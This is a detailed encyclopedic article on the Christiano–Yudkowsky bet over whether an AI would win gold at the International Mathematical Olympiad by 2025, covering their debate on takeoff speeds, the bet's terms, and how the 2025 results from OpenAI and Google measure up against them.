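# The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025

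## The disagreement about takeoff and the search for something to bet on

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, gave different odds that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, by the end of 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. They staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. That was just enough for gold, according to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

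The bet was a proxy for a larger disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has long argued that AI much smarter than people will by default kill everyone. Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, in 2021. He also regards AI as a serious danger, but he expects years of visible and growing upheaval first. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of written discussions with people who disagreed with him, mostly on the chat service Discord. MIRI began publishing the transcripts that November as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations.

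### Two pictures of takeoff

Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky goes through section by section at the start of their first transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put the current rate at 3 to 4%, which doubles output in about twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. The alternative is a hard takeoff, a sudden jump to overwhelmingly powerful AI without years of large and visible effects beforehand.

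Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy. If a project could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much for an AI able only to transform it, and earned six months of enormous profits. Once many firms are chasing those profits, a newcomer can hardly leap far ahead, because its rivals have already made the easy improvements. Christiano guessed in the chat that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and that the total would reach trillions before the critical period. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If a system could bootstrap itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another could have done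 it in a month, and that one would have got there first.

Yudkowsky did not dispute that there would be precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, it was almost critical and produced next to nothing. Each generation of neutrons in a chain reaction is some multiple of the one before, and the reaction dies away if that multiple is 0.999 but keeps growing if it is 1.001, though the two piles are nearly identical. Chimpanzees, Yudkowsky went on, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. And AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, added only a little to the AI techniques of its day, yet it broke the trend in playing strength.

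He also thought world output was a poor measure of AI progress. He said designing a vaccine already took only about a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so making design easier would change little. He expected regulators to keep weak AI out of housing and much else too, and output to stay on its usual track until an AI could bypass human institutions. In his central scenario, growth continues at about 5% a year and then everyone dies within seconds.

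Christiano's best answer to the chimpanzee argument is that evolution did not optimise for usefulness to an economy. A process changes smoothly on the measure it optimises but can jump on others. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so it should rise steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the chimpanzee case is evidence about how minds work, regardless of what evolution optimised. Natural selection could add only a limited number of genes after humans and chimpanzees diverged, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities at once. Some small design changes, he argued, must therefore produce large gains in ability. That seems to follow, but it leaves open whether AI developers will find such a change before or after weaker systems have transformed the economy, which is what the two disagree about.

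Christiano gave figures for progress in Go in a further conversation on 20 and 21 September with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who broadly shared Christiano's outlook. According to data compiled before AlphaGo existed, Go programs had gained about one "stone", the unit in which players grade their strength, each year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. DeepMind's 2017 successor was some 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. At the old pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five. After allowing for extra hardware and generous measurement, Christiano estimated that the 2017 program was roughly ten years ahead of the trend.

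Ten years is a large break with trend by most standards, so his defence rests mainly on his explanation that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. Jumps happen in fields where little is at stake and so few people work.

Yudkowsky pressed hardest on this link between money and importance. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of world spending on travelling machines, as the first atomic pile did of military research. He argued that trillions of dollars could likewise go into AI in general while little went into the design that mattered, and that somebody could spend $1 billion on that design before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano answered that the atomic bomb was the most extreme example in history, and that it took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Aeroplanes,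 he said, needed long improvement before they mattered, and by then they were an industry. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to arrive like an innovation and Christiano expected it to arrive like the output of an industry, a description of their difference that both men accepted as fair.

### Why a bet was hard to find

The two could not settle from history which comparison was right, and Christiano wanted predictions. He particularly objected to Yudkowsky's repeated claim that people persuaded by arguments for smooth progress get "caught flatfooted" by events such as AlphaGo or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano had not felt caught out, and he thought anyone who claims credit for such surprises should say beforehand what they expect. He offered to bet on nearly any topic Yudkowsky chose, including the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, scores on standard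 tests, robotics, wages and the price of computing.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because both forecast the next few years by looking up the trend and extending it. If Christiano predicted that computer chips would stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky would too, since he claimed no special knowledge of chips. He did expect some trends to break upwards, but he could not say which, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have named Go as one of them. Cotra suggested betting on a basket of tests, so that Yudkowsky would need only some of them to break from trend. He was tempted to buy insurance against upward breaks, but suspected that Christiano would allow for as many surprises as the past contains and so charge the market price. In November, in a conversation with several commenters that he and Christiano continued over three days, Yudkowsky said that on his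 worldview the future is mostly not very predictable, "with a few rare exceptions".

Their forecasts for Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI had released that summer, show the mismatch. Christiano guessed that revenue would quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced greatly in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Expectations that broad made it hard for him to either win or lose a bet on Codex. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's confidence about how AI development would end. If AI is going to depart so sharply from trend in its last phase, he argued, the same understanding of AI should yield some unusual prediction about the period before it.

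Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction in September. He expected the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it to keep shrinking, as it had between chess and Go. Christiano proposed estimating how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an IMO medallist. Yudkowsky feared that once someone collected the historical figures, he and Christiano would extrapolate the same trend and agree again. The two then stopped discussing the Olympiad.

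The November exchange produced one real test by accident. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, whereas DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky suggested that this, if true, would falsify Christiano's view. But MuZero had apparently reached a higher standard with its extra training, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated the like-for-like gain at about fourfold. Christiano reckoned that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was unremarkable. DeepMind then published similar results of its own. Yudkowsky conceded the point, and the episode counts modestly for Christiano, who had said from the start that the result would look ordinary. It also shows how much the argument could depend on background facts that neither man knew offhand.

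Yudkowsky also named events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view of takeoff was right than if his own was. In a comment on Christiano's 2022 post about the bet, he listed three: programmers at the level of Mike Blume earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single AI model.

Christiano did not recognise two of these as his own predictions. He never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after humanity had faced the danger of misaligned AI. The $10 trillion figure seems to come from his September chat with colleagues, in which he guessed that the entire project of building transformative AI would cost roughly that much. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution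 did. His estimate included chip factories, data centres and research, so it was not for a single model.

Christiano predicted the economic doubling and was glad to bet on it. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided that both men agreed automation was the cause. The payout was a problem, because Yudkowsky could win early only once the end of the world looked too close to allow four years of growth, and by then he would have little use for the credit. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

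### Theorem proving and the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found something to bet on in November, while arguing in the comments under the first published transcript. While listing things he expected of AI, Christiano remarked in passing that theorem proving might become a useful bellwether, because it would let people judge large models without multi-billion-dollar investments. Yudkowsky noticed that he might be the more optimistic of the two about theorem proving. He did not expect automated proof to be profitable, but he could imagine amazing demonstrations, and he asked what Christiano thought machines would still be unable to do in five years.

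Christiano said he would extrapolate in roughly straight lines from the results of GPT-f, an OpenAI language model that wrote proofs. His median guess was that in five years automated solvers would manage 10% of the problems on the IMO's shortlist, excluding geometry and a class of inequalities that suit computers. He thought an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky replied that the field seemed to be missing one trick, comparable to the combination of neural networks with tree search that had made AlphaGo possible. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and AI mastering the IMO in 2024. Christiano would be very surprised. The IMO therefore gave them a dated event with a public result, where a sudden jump in AI performance would favour Yudkowsky's view before any AI catastrophe.

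The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students, and Christiano took part in it in 2008. Each country may send up to six contestants, who have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and nearly all of them ask for a proof. Markers award up to seven points per problem, with part marks for real progress, so a perfect score is 42. After marking, the jury of national team leaders sets that year's medal cutoffs from the distribution of scores, so the cutoffs vary with the difficulty of the problems. About half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Gold usually takes about five full solutions, though in some years four have been enough.

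Each day's paper customarily runs from easy to hard. Problems 1 and 4 open the two days and are often nearly mechanical for a well-trained contestant, 2 and 5 are harder, and 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. This order reflects what humans find difficult, and a late geometry problem may be easier for a computer than an early combinatorics problem. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), no AI system had achieved a gold-medal score by the eve of the July 2025 contest in Australia.

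Christiano and Yudkowsky had an existing test to build on. In 2019, a group of researchers in automated reasoning had announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which asks for an AI that can win gold. To keep human judgement out of the marking, they proposed giving the AI each problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and requiring a formal proof that a computer can check line by line. The AI would have the same hours as a human contestant and unlimited computing power, but no internet access and no part marks. Its makers would also have to release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest, although this condition had little to do with whether an AI could do the mathematics.

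## Setting the probabilities and the terms

A reader of the comment thread introduced the first number in the exchange, from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Metaculus then gave about an 8% chance that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky put his own probability at 16% or more, at least double that figure, and said he would have to look into the field before he could say how much more. The 8% may understate the users' confidence in the technology, because Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers only open-source systems, and another commenter thought a winning system was unlikely to be open.

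Christiano's initial estimates, made before he had looked at any problems, were much lower. He put gold in 2024, the year Yudkowsky had mentioned, at about 1%, then at perhaps 2%, and gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Yudkowsky admitted that the size of the gap made him nervous and had probably moved his considered view towards Christiano's, but he thought they should compare the estimates each had formed independently.

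Yudkowsky also asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. He said that sceptics keep saying a feat is more than four years away until it is two years away. He had once asked a gathering of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, a test in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. AI passed it the year after the two-year period ended.

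Christiano replied that his range depends on how long and solid a trend he has to extend. For theorem proving, he had almost no trend to extend. Few people had invested in it, so a laboratory could raise its computing power by several orders of magnitude and find many easy improvements. He still doubted that this would be enough for gold. His answer gives little support for a figure as low as 4% beyond his sense of how hard the problems are.

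Another reader wanted a bet on something Yudkowsky thought more likely than not. Yudkowsky said he could hardly find anything to which he would give a 75% chance and Christiano 25%. Both men therefore expected the AI to fail but disagreed about how surprising a success would be.

### The review of ten past Olympiads

Christiano first worked from his memories of competing in 2008. He guessed that simple automation with no deep learning could solve 5 to 10% of IMO problems, and that a fairly serious effort with somewhat better learning methods might reach 20 to 40%. He remembered that gold usually required solving five of the six problems. He then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and asked whether a very impressive automated prover could have won gold each year.

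It mattered a great deal how many problems the AI could miss and still win gold. Without partial credit, solving four problems earns 28 points and solving five earns 35. The AI can therefore miss two problems if the gold cutoff is 28 or lower, but only one if it is 29.

| Year | Problems it could miss | Christiano's verdict | His reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Two | Possible | 3 and 6 both look open to brute force |
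| 2012 | Two | Tough but possible | 3 and 6 look hard, but it can skip them |
| 2013 | One | Probably not | 6 seems hard and 2 very hard |
| 2014 | One | Probably not | Likely to fail 6 and either 2 or 5 |
| 2015 | Two | Possible | 6 is probably hard; 3 has even odds of being simple for a machine |
| 2016 | One | Probably not | 3 and 6 look hard; 2 and 5 are risky |
| 2017 | Two | Tough but possible | 3 looks out of reach and 6 hard |
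| 2018 | One | Tough but possible | 3 is probably hard and 5 may be |
| 2019 | One | Tough but possible | 3 seems hard; 5 is uncertain |
| 2020 | One | Unlikely | 3 and 6 are probably out of reach; 4 or 5 could go wrong |

Christiano had badly underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold. Four were enough in four of the ten years, and he thought gold was at least conceivable for an AI in all four. In the four years when he thought gold was unlikely, the AI would have needed five. When four are enough, an AI can skip the two problems that require real invention and still win gold. A laboratory could also enter every summer until an easy paper came up. Christiano thought a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI would probably earn an honourable mention, with a reasonable chance of bronze, and that the publicity might lead to a larger effort later.

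But an AI would have to be surprisingly good to win gold even on one of the easier papers, and such a paper would have to come up by 2025. Christiano put the chance of gold at 8% and said that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him too.

Christiano returned to this revision in 2025, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on the bet. He called his early figures a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in a field one knows. Yudkowsky had also picked the subject on which they differed most, which made it likelier that Christiano was wrong there. Christiano had changed his number within the week, without any news about AI, so he thought the correction had little to do with AI forecasting. He suspected that even his final figure was too low because he had wanted to stay consistent. If so,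 the two men's real views were somewhat closer than 8% and 16%.

### The hardest problem

Christiano kept the 4% but applied it to a harder claim, that an AI built before the contest would solve the hardest problem of the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 IMO. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Under that procedure, the hardest problem is problem 6, unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. In either case, it is problem 3. The exceptions steer the choice away from geometry, where he expected machines to do well, and towards combinatorics, which often needs an idea specific to the problem.

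Christiano was much less confident about the chance of a lower medal. In his February 2022 post on the bet, he gave a rough 20% for "bronze or silver" and said he had hardly thought about it. Neither man would gain or lose credit from such a result.

Readers with olympiad experience doubted that either claim measured what Christiano wanted. One had won a silver medal at the 2016 IMO and served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest. They argued that gold was far easier for a machine than the hardest problem, because brute force could do most of what gold required. To contestants, "bashing" a problem means working through a long calculation instead of finding an idea. IMO juries pay little attention to a bash that would take a good contestant more than a few hours, but a computer can do it quickly.

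If a paper has two geometry problems, existing equation solvers could probably solve both once somebody had put them into algebra, for 14 points. An AI would then need the easiest combinatorics problem and one from algebra or number theory to reach 28. The commenter said a specialised program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper while being far from able to solve problem 6.

Christiano found this quite plausible. He agreed that machines could do most geometry and several standard types of algebra and number theory problem, and said this was why his figure for gold had risen so much. But he thought that in a typical year such a program would still face problems it couldn't solve. He had always been more confident that the hardest problems, especially the improvised ones, are very hard for machines. Solving those problems is closely tied to winning gold for human contestants but only loosely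 for machines, so a program with good calculating tools and a paper that suited it could have won the bet for Yudkowsky without disproving that belief.

Another commenter pointed out that the problem defined as "hardest" might be easy for a program. Problem 3 of the 2005 IMO was an inequality that a program could prove in one line by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. This commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold. Christiano conceded much of the point. He guessed a 10% chance that one of the four contests would have an inequality of this kind as its "hardest" problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Those figures alone give 5%, more than the 4% he had assigned to the claim. He kept the 4% and said that readers could mark him down if his prediction failed this way, though he would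 regard the failure as a technicality.

### What the February 2022 post fixed

Just after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two IMO problems and many from easier American contests, Christiano wrote down the terms. In his summary, both probabilities were for an AI "made before the IMO" winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. He invited Yudkowsky to revise his number over the next few weeks. A figure of "at least 16%" would have let Yudkowsky claim afterwards that he had been more confident than he said, so after emailing him, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

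A commenter who favoured Yudkowsky's side believed most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano thought most AI academics would side with him, but he admitted he was somewhat uneasy. He wished his own probability were closer to 50% and that Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

The deadline remained imprecise. In November, Yudkowsky had objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that the software be open-source, because a laboratory could have the ability and decline to publish. He therefore restated his 16% as the chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He added that a laboratory might show this on past IMO problems that it had kept out of the AI's training. In his post, Christiano quoted the statement only up to the date, omitting the remark about past problems, and used the stricter condition that the AI exist before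 the contest. A system finished in October 2025 could therefore meet Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's.

Christiano was also willing to drop the open-source condition. He did not expect any company to publish its model, and he was not very worried about judging whether an AI had merely memorised solutions. But a trader on Manifold pointed out that if the public has the software before the first day of the Olympiad, everyone can be sure that the AI never saw the problems. Otherwise, they have to trust the developer. Another trader noted that solutions appear online almost the next day, and so expected any model available by December to have seen them.

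The market added a complication because it would resolve YES if either man acknowledged a success. Its creator took the end of 2025 as the deadline unless Yudkowsky said otherwise. Early in 2025, traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model could settle the matter by scoring gold on the 2024 paper. Christiano answered on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest, with an AI built beforehand, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. When a trader there asked Yudkowsky how he would rule on unclear cases, he replied that he and Christiano would presumably work out how the debate had settled and, he hoped, write it up.

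### Christiano's criteria for the 2025 contest

By 12 July 2025, three days before the first paper, Christiano had posted detailed criteria on Manifold. He would concede if a company credibly announced that its AI had met them:

- The AI must solve enough problems completely to reach the gold cutoff, with no part marks. Christiano took this from the IMO Grand Challenge. It rules out a medal pieced together from half-finished arguments, and it avoids most disputes over marking. He had no wish to quibble over six points against seven.

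- Proofs may be formal, in any system, or in natural language to the standard expected of contestants. The Grand Challenge would have excluded a capable AI that did not write in Lean. People may translate the problems into a formal language, but the translation must not make them easier for a human contestant. If a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, the AI has to find the answer itself. Otherwise the translators could do part of the mathematics.

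- A system working in natural language must submit one final proof per problem. It may write many drafts, provided that it picks the winner itself. This stops its developers from searching a hundred attempts for the one that works.

- The AI must keep to the contestants' four and a half hours a day. With unlimited time, a program that listed every provable theorem in turn would eventually solve anything. If a company reports times only for the problems its AI solved, Christiano assumes that the AI divided the remaining time equally among the others. Suppose it solves problem 4 almost instantly and takes two hours over problem 5. It gets credit for both, since an equal split leaves two and a quarter hours each for 5 and 6. Had problem 5 taken three hours, it would not count. If the company will not give any times, and the design seems to benefit from very heavy computing, he assumes that it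 ran over.

- Before 15 July the developers must have written the software, built the computer cluster and chosen the version they would enter. This guards against adjusting the AI to the published problems, and against entering a hundred systems and reporting the luckiest. One system may still divide its computing power among a hundred approaches, if an automatic rule chooses between them. Christiano would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, and would grow more suspicious after that.

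- A company may grade its own proofs, and Christiano accepts the result if it looks defensible. The bet then does not depend on whether official markers agree to take part. In a doubtful case he would estimate the probability that the proofs would have earned full marks, with an effective team leader arguing for them before the jury. He would lean towards pessimism about proofs too long for any human to have written.

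The grading rule is the most lenient of these. In June 2025 a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) argued that the human contestants' graders should also grade the AI's work, rather than the developers. Christiano's version is reasonably safe if companies publish their proofs, because other mathematicians can then find any errors.

Christiano also tried to settle the deadline. He acknowledged that he too had once spoken of "end of 2025", but said he had used the Grand Challenge's definition when he gave the 8%, and that Yudkowsky had never corrected it. He would have said about 10% if the terms had allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until December. That difference is small compared with the gap between 8% and 16%. He thought that letting an AI attempt any past IMO at any time would have deserved a far higher probability, but that this was obviously not what they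 had meant. Yudkowsky's November remark about past problems is closer to that reading than Christiano acknowledged.

If Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt late in 2025, Christiano would conclude that they had been predicting different events. He wrote that he would not love the claim but would not call it crazy, and he expected the market to resolve YES in that case.

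## Judging whether the 2025 results met the terms

### The silver-level result of 2024

An AI first came close to gold in July 2024. Google DeepMind ran two systems on that year's problems: AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which specializes in geometry. Together they solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point below the gold cutoff. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025), who coordinated the company's effort the following year, write that experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and that the computing took two to three days.

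That result would have failed two of the bet's terms. The bet did not count part marks, so a score one point short of gold meant the systems needed to solve another whole problem. They also took longer than the four and a half hours a day that contestants get. A commenter in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, an online discussion of the result, worked out from DeepMind's figures that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds and that the other problems took up to three days. Another commenter thought it a bit of a cop-out to disqualify the systems on time, since DeepMind could probably have spread the same search over more computers. The bet did allow unlimited computing power, but somebody would have had to actually run the faster search. Translating the problems by hand would not in itself have broken the terms.

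The same commenter also suspected that the translators had given AlphaProof the answers. Problems 1, 2 and 6 ask contestants to find an answer and prove it, and finding it is often a good part of the work. A Lean statement of such a problem can include the answer, so that the AI only has to prove it. The commenter later marked this objection as probably retracted, but was still confused about what DeepMind had done. If the objection had been right, AlphaProof would have lost credit for three of the four problems under Christiano's rule that the AI must find the answer itself. Nobody had to settle this, because the result fell short on score and time anyway.

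In his July 2025 comment on Manifold, Christiano said the problems solved in 2024 matched well with the kinds he had expected machines to solve. He estimated that a program with those strengths would win gold in 10 to 20% of years, when the exam happened to suit it.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

The 2025 contestants sat their papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July Alexander Wei, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025) copied much of the announcement that day in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei described the system as an experimental reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs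 in natural language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. They gave full marks for problems 1 to 5, a total of 35 points. The model offered no solution to problem 6.

OpenAI published the proofs but had not arranged for the IMO to mark them. Noam Brown, who worked on the project, said the organisers had written about two months earlier to propose a contest using formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural-language reasoning, and Brown said nobody raised the possibility of a natural-language contest. He also said the team had trained the model on carefully chosen mathematical data, but that the model looked nothing up during the test.

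Google announced on 21 July that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved the same five problems, also for 35 points. In Deep Think mode, the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before giving a final answer. According to Luong and Lockhart, it worked in natural language from the official problem descriptions and stayed within the time limit. Google had trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Google also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

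IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria they use for contestants' scripts. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

### The terms one by one

Both scores were exactly at the gold cutoff. If one proof had failed, that company would have scored 28 points under Christiano's rule against partial credit. His other terms mostly concern what happened before and during the attempt, which outsiders could see much less of.

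| Term | OpenAI's model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete solutions | Public proofs; full marks from three former medallists | Public proofs; full marks from IMO coordinators |
| The AI finds any answer the problem asks for | OpenAI's word that it saw only the official statements | Google's word for the same |
| Four and a half hours a day | OpenAI's word | Google's word |
| One final proof, which the AI itself selects | No clear statement | Google's description fits, but gives no number of attempts |
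| Software and version fixed before 15 July | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| Attempt within a week of the contest | Yes: public on 19 July | Yes: public on 21 July |

The marking is the best supported of these, although one of the contest's graders disliked how companies described it. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post written the day after Google's announcement, the grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company, which the post does not name, had taken laptops to graders and asked them to mark the company's solutions on the spot. Google had much stronger support than an informal opinion from a grader, because the IMO president publicly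 confirmed its score. Christiano had also agreed to accept even a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

OpenAI needed that concession more, since it had chosen its own markers. Its proofs also read strangely. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, compared them to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Christiano had asked for the style and standards of human contestants, so a strict judge could have objected. But IMO markers look for a complete argument, and anyone could check these proofs for gaps. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* had read some of the two companies' solutions and thought they were complete, though OpenAI's were oddly worded.

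It was also much harder to accidentally give the AI an answer in 2025. Myers (2025), who posted Lean versions of the problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, pointed out that all five non-geometry problems asked contestants to determine something. Four of the five problems the models solved were of this kind. A model that reads the official statement has to find the answer itself, so the suspicion about AlphaProof does not apply to the 2025 results if the companies described their inputs truthfully.

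The evidence that the systems met the time limit is the companies' own word, though both were definite about it. Luong and Lockhart wrote "within the 4.5-hour competition time limit", which might even mean that their system did all six problems in one session, while contestants get two sessions. Christiano's formula for dividing up a partly reported running time was not needed.

It is less clear when the companies settled on their systems. Neither Wei nor Luong and Lockhart said whether the companies had done so by 15 July. Wei wrote that OpenAI had evaluated its "models" but then described what "the model" had done, so OpenAI may have tried several and reported the best. Brown said the techniques were so recent that the result surprised many of OpenAI's researchers. Four days is very little time to train a new model, but it is plenty of time to choose between existing ones or rewrite a prompt.

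Both companies were within the week for which Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it had held back an announcement on Friday 18 July at the IMO board's request, so Google probably had its result by then.

The companies said equally little about how many attempts they had made. Deep Think pursues several solutions at once, which is within the terms provided that no person chooses which one to submit. For OpenAI, the only hint is Wei's remark that the model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6, so it presumably had some way of judging its own drafts.

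A third company, the start-up Harmonic, reached the same score by a different method, reporting formal proofs of problems 1 to 5 by its system Aristotle. Harmonic had said around the time of Google's announcement that it had already taken part, but it withheld its results until 28 July, as the IMO board had asked. Nobody has to trust a marker with formal proofs, but people still have to check that the Lean statements match the original problems and that nobody supplied the answers. Myers wanted all companies with formal entries to use the same version of the problems so that their results would be comparable.

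### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, warned against reading much into these scores. He described a hypothetical team leader who bends the rules of the Olympiad. The leader might give the students several days per problem, or rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The students might have textbooks, software and the internet, or all six might work together on one problem. The leader could steer them towards promising approaches and submit only the best of their six scripts. If none of the scripts was good, the team could withdraw without disclosing that it had entered.

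The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not count on bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold under some of these. Tao concluded that comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, are unsafe unless someone other than the competitors controls the test. He said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods the developers had not disclosed beforehand, and added that he was not criticizing any one company. Dolinar partly agreed. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying that the IMO cannot validate the methods, including how much computing the companies used, whether people intervened, and whether the results could be reproduced.

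Much of Tao's list does not affect the bet, because the bet's terms permitted the same advantages. They allowed unlimited computing power, so an AI could do in four and a half hours what would take a student years, and a hundred copies of it could work together. Christiano had also ruled on silent withdrawals, at least between companies, by saying that if a hundred companies each made an attempt, he would count a single success. That rule is generous, since one of the hundred could succeed by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for OpenAI and Google solving the same five problems in the same week.

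Three items on the list matter here: help from people during the test, a human choice among finished proofs, and repeated attempts inside one company. Any of these would have broken Christiano's terms, or at least their spirit, and no outsider could rule them out.

Google's hints and its collection of solutions are a milder case. A contestant may not bring notes into the exam, but has usually spent years studying past solutions and taking advice from coaches. Christiano's criteria did not forbid material that a company had prepared in advance. Hints about a particular problem would be more serious, because suggesting a method to a contestant during the exam would be cheating. According to the commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, people who tried the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 problems had added phrases such as "Let's proceed by induction" after the problem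 statement. Google described its hints as general, but as far as the commenter knew, neither company had published its prompts.

The results OpenAI and Google announced are easier to believe because Huang and Yang also reached gold level on the 2025 paper, using publicly available models weaker than the companies' unreleased ones. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they describe a procedure in which a model drafts a proof, then repeatedly checks and repairs it. Their result could not have won the bet, because they reported it after the contest and one of their models, GPT-5, came out only in August.

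Tao's warning is therefore sound when comparing models, but it matters less for the bet, which needed only one credible success.

### The hardest-problem claim

Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the "hardest" problem, and this did not happen. In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics, about a sequence in which, from some point on, each term counts how often the previous term has already appeared. Problem 6 was algebra and involved finding an unknown function from an equation. This is one of the two cases in which Christiano's rule uses problem 3 instead of problem 6, so problem 3 was the "hardest" of 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve it.

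In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which *AlphaProof and the IMO* counts as one of the two hardest in the exam. If the bet's rule had always picked problem 6 as the hardest, Christiano would have come much closer to losing and would probably have had to rely on the time limit. A trader on Manifold thought AlphaProof was arguably lucky that problem 6 was a functional equation. The two problems that DeepMind's systems failed to solve that year were both combinatorics, the subject that Christiano's rule favours.

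In 2025 the rule selects problem 6. Problem 3 was a number theory problem about functions that the paper called "bonza". According to vEnhance, one of the coordinators who marked it, a function f is bonza if f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b, and contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) never exceeds cn. Problem 6 was a combinatorics problem about covering a large grid with rectangular tiles. Neither of Christiano's exceptions applies, and OpenAI, Google and Harmonic all failed to solve problem 6.

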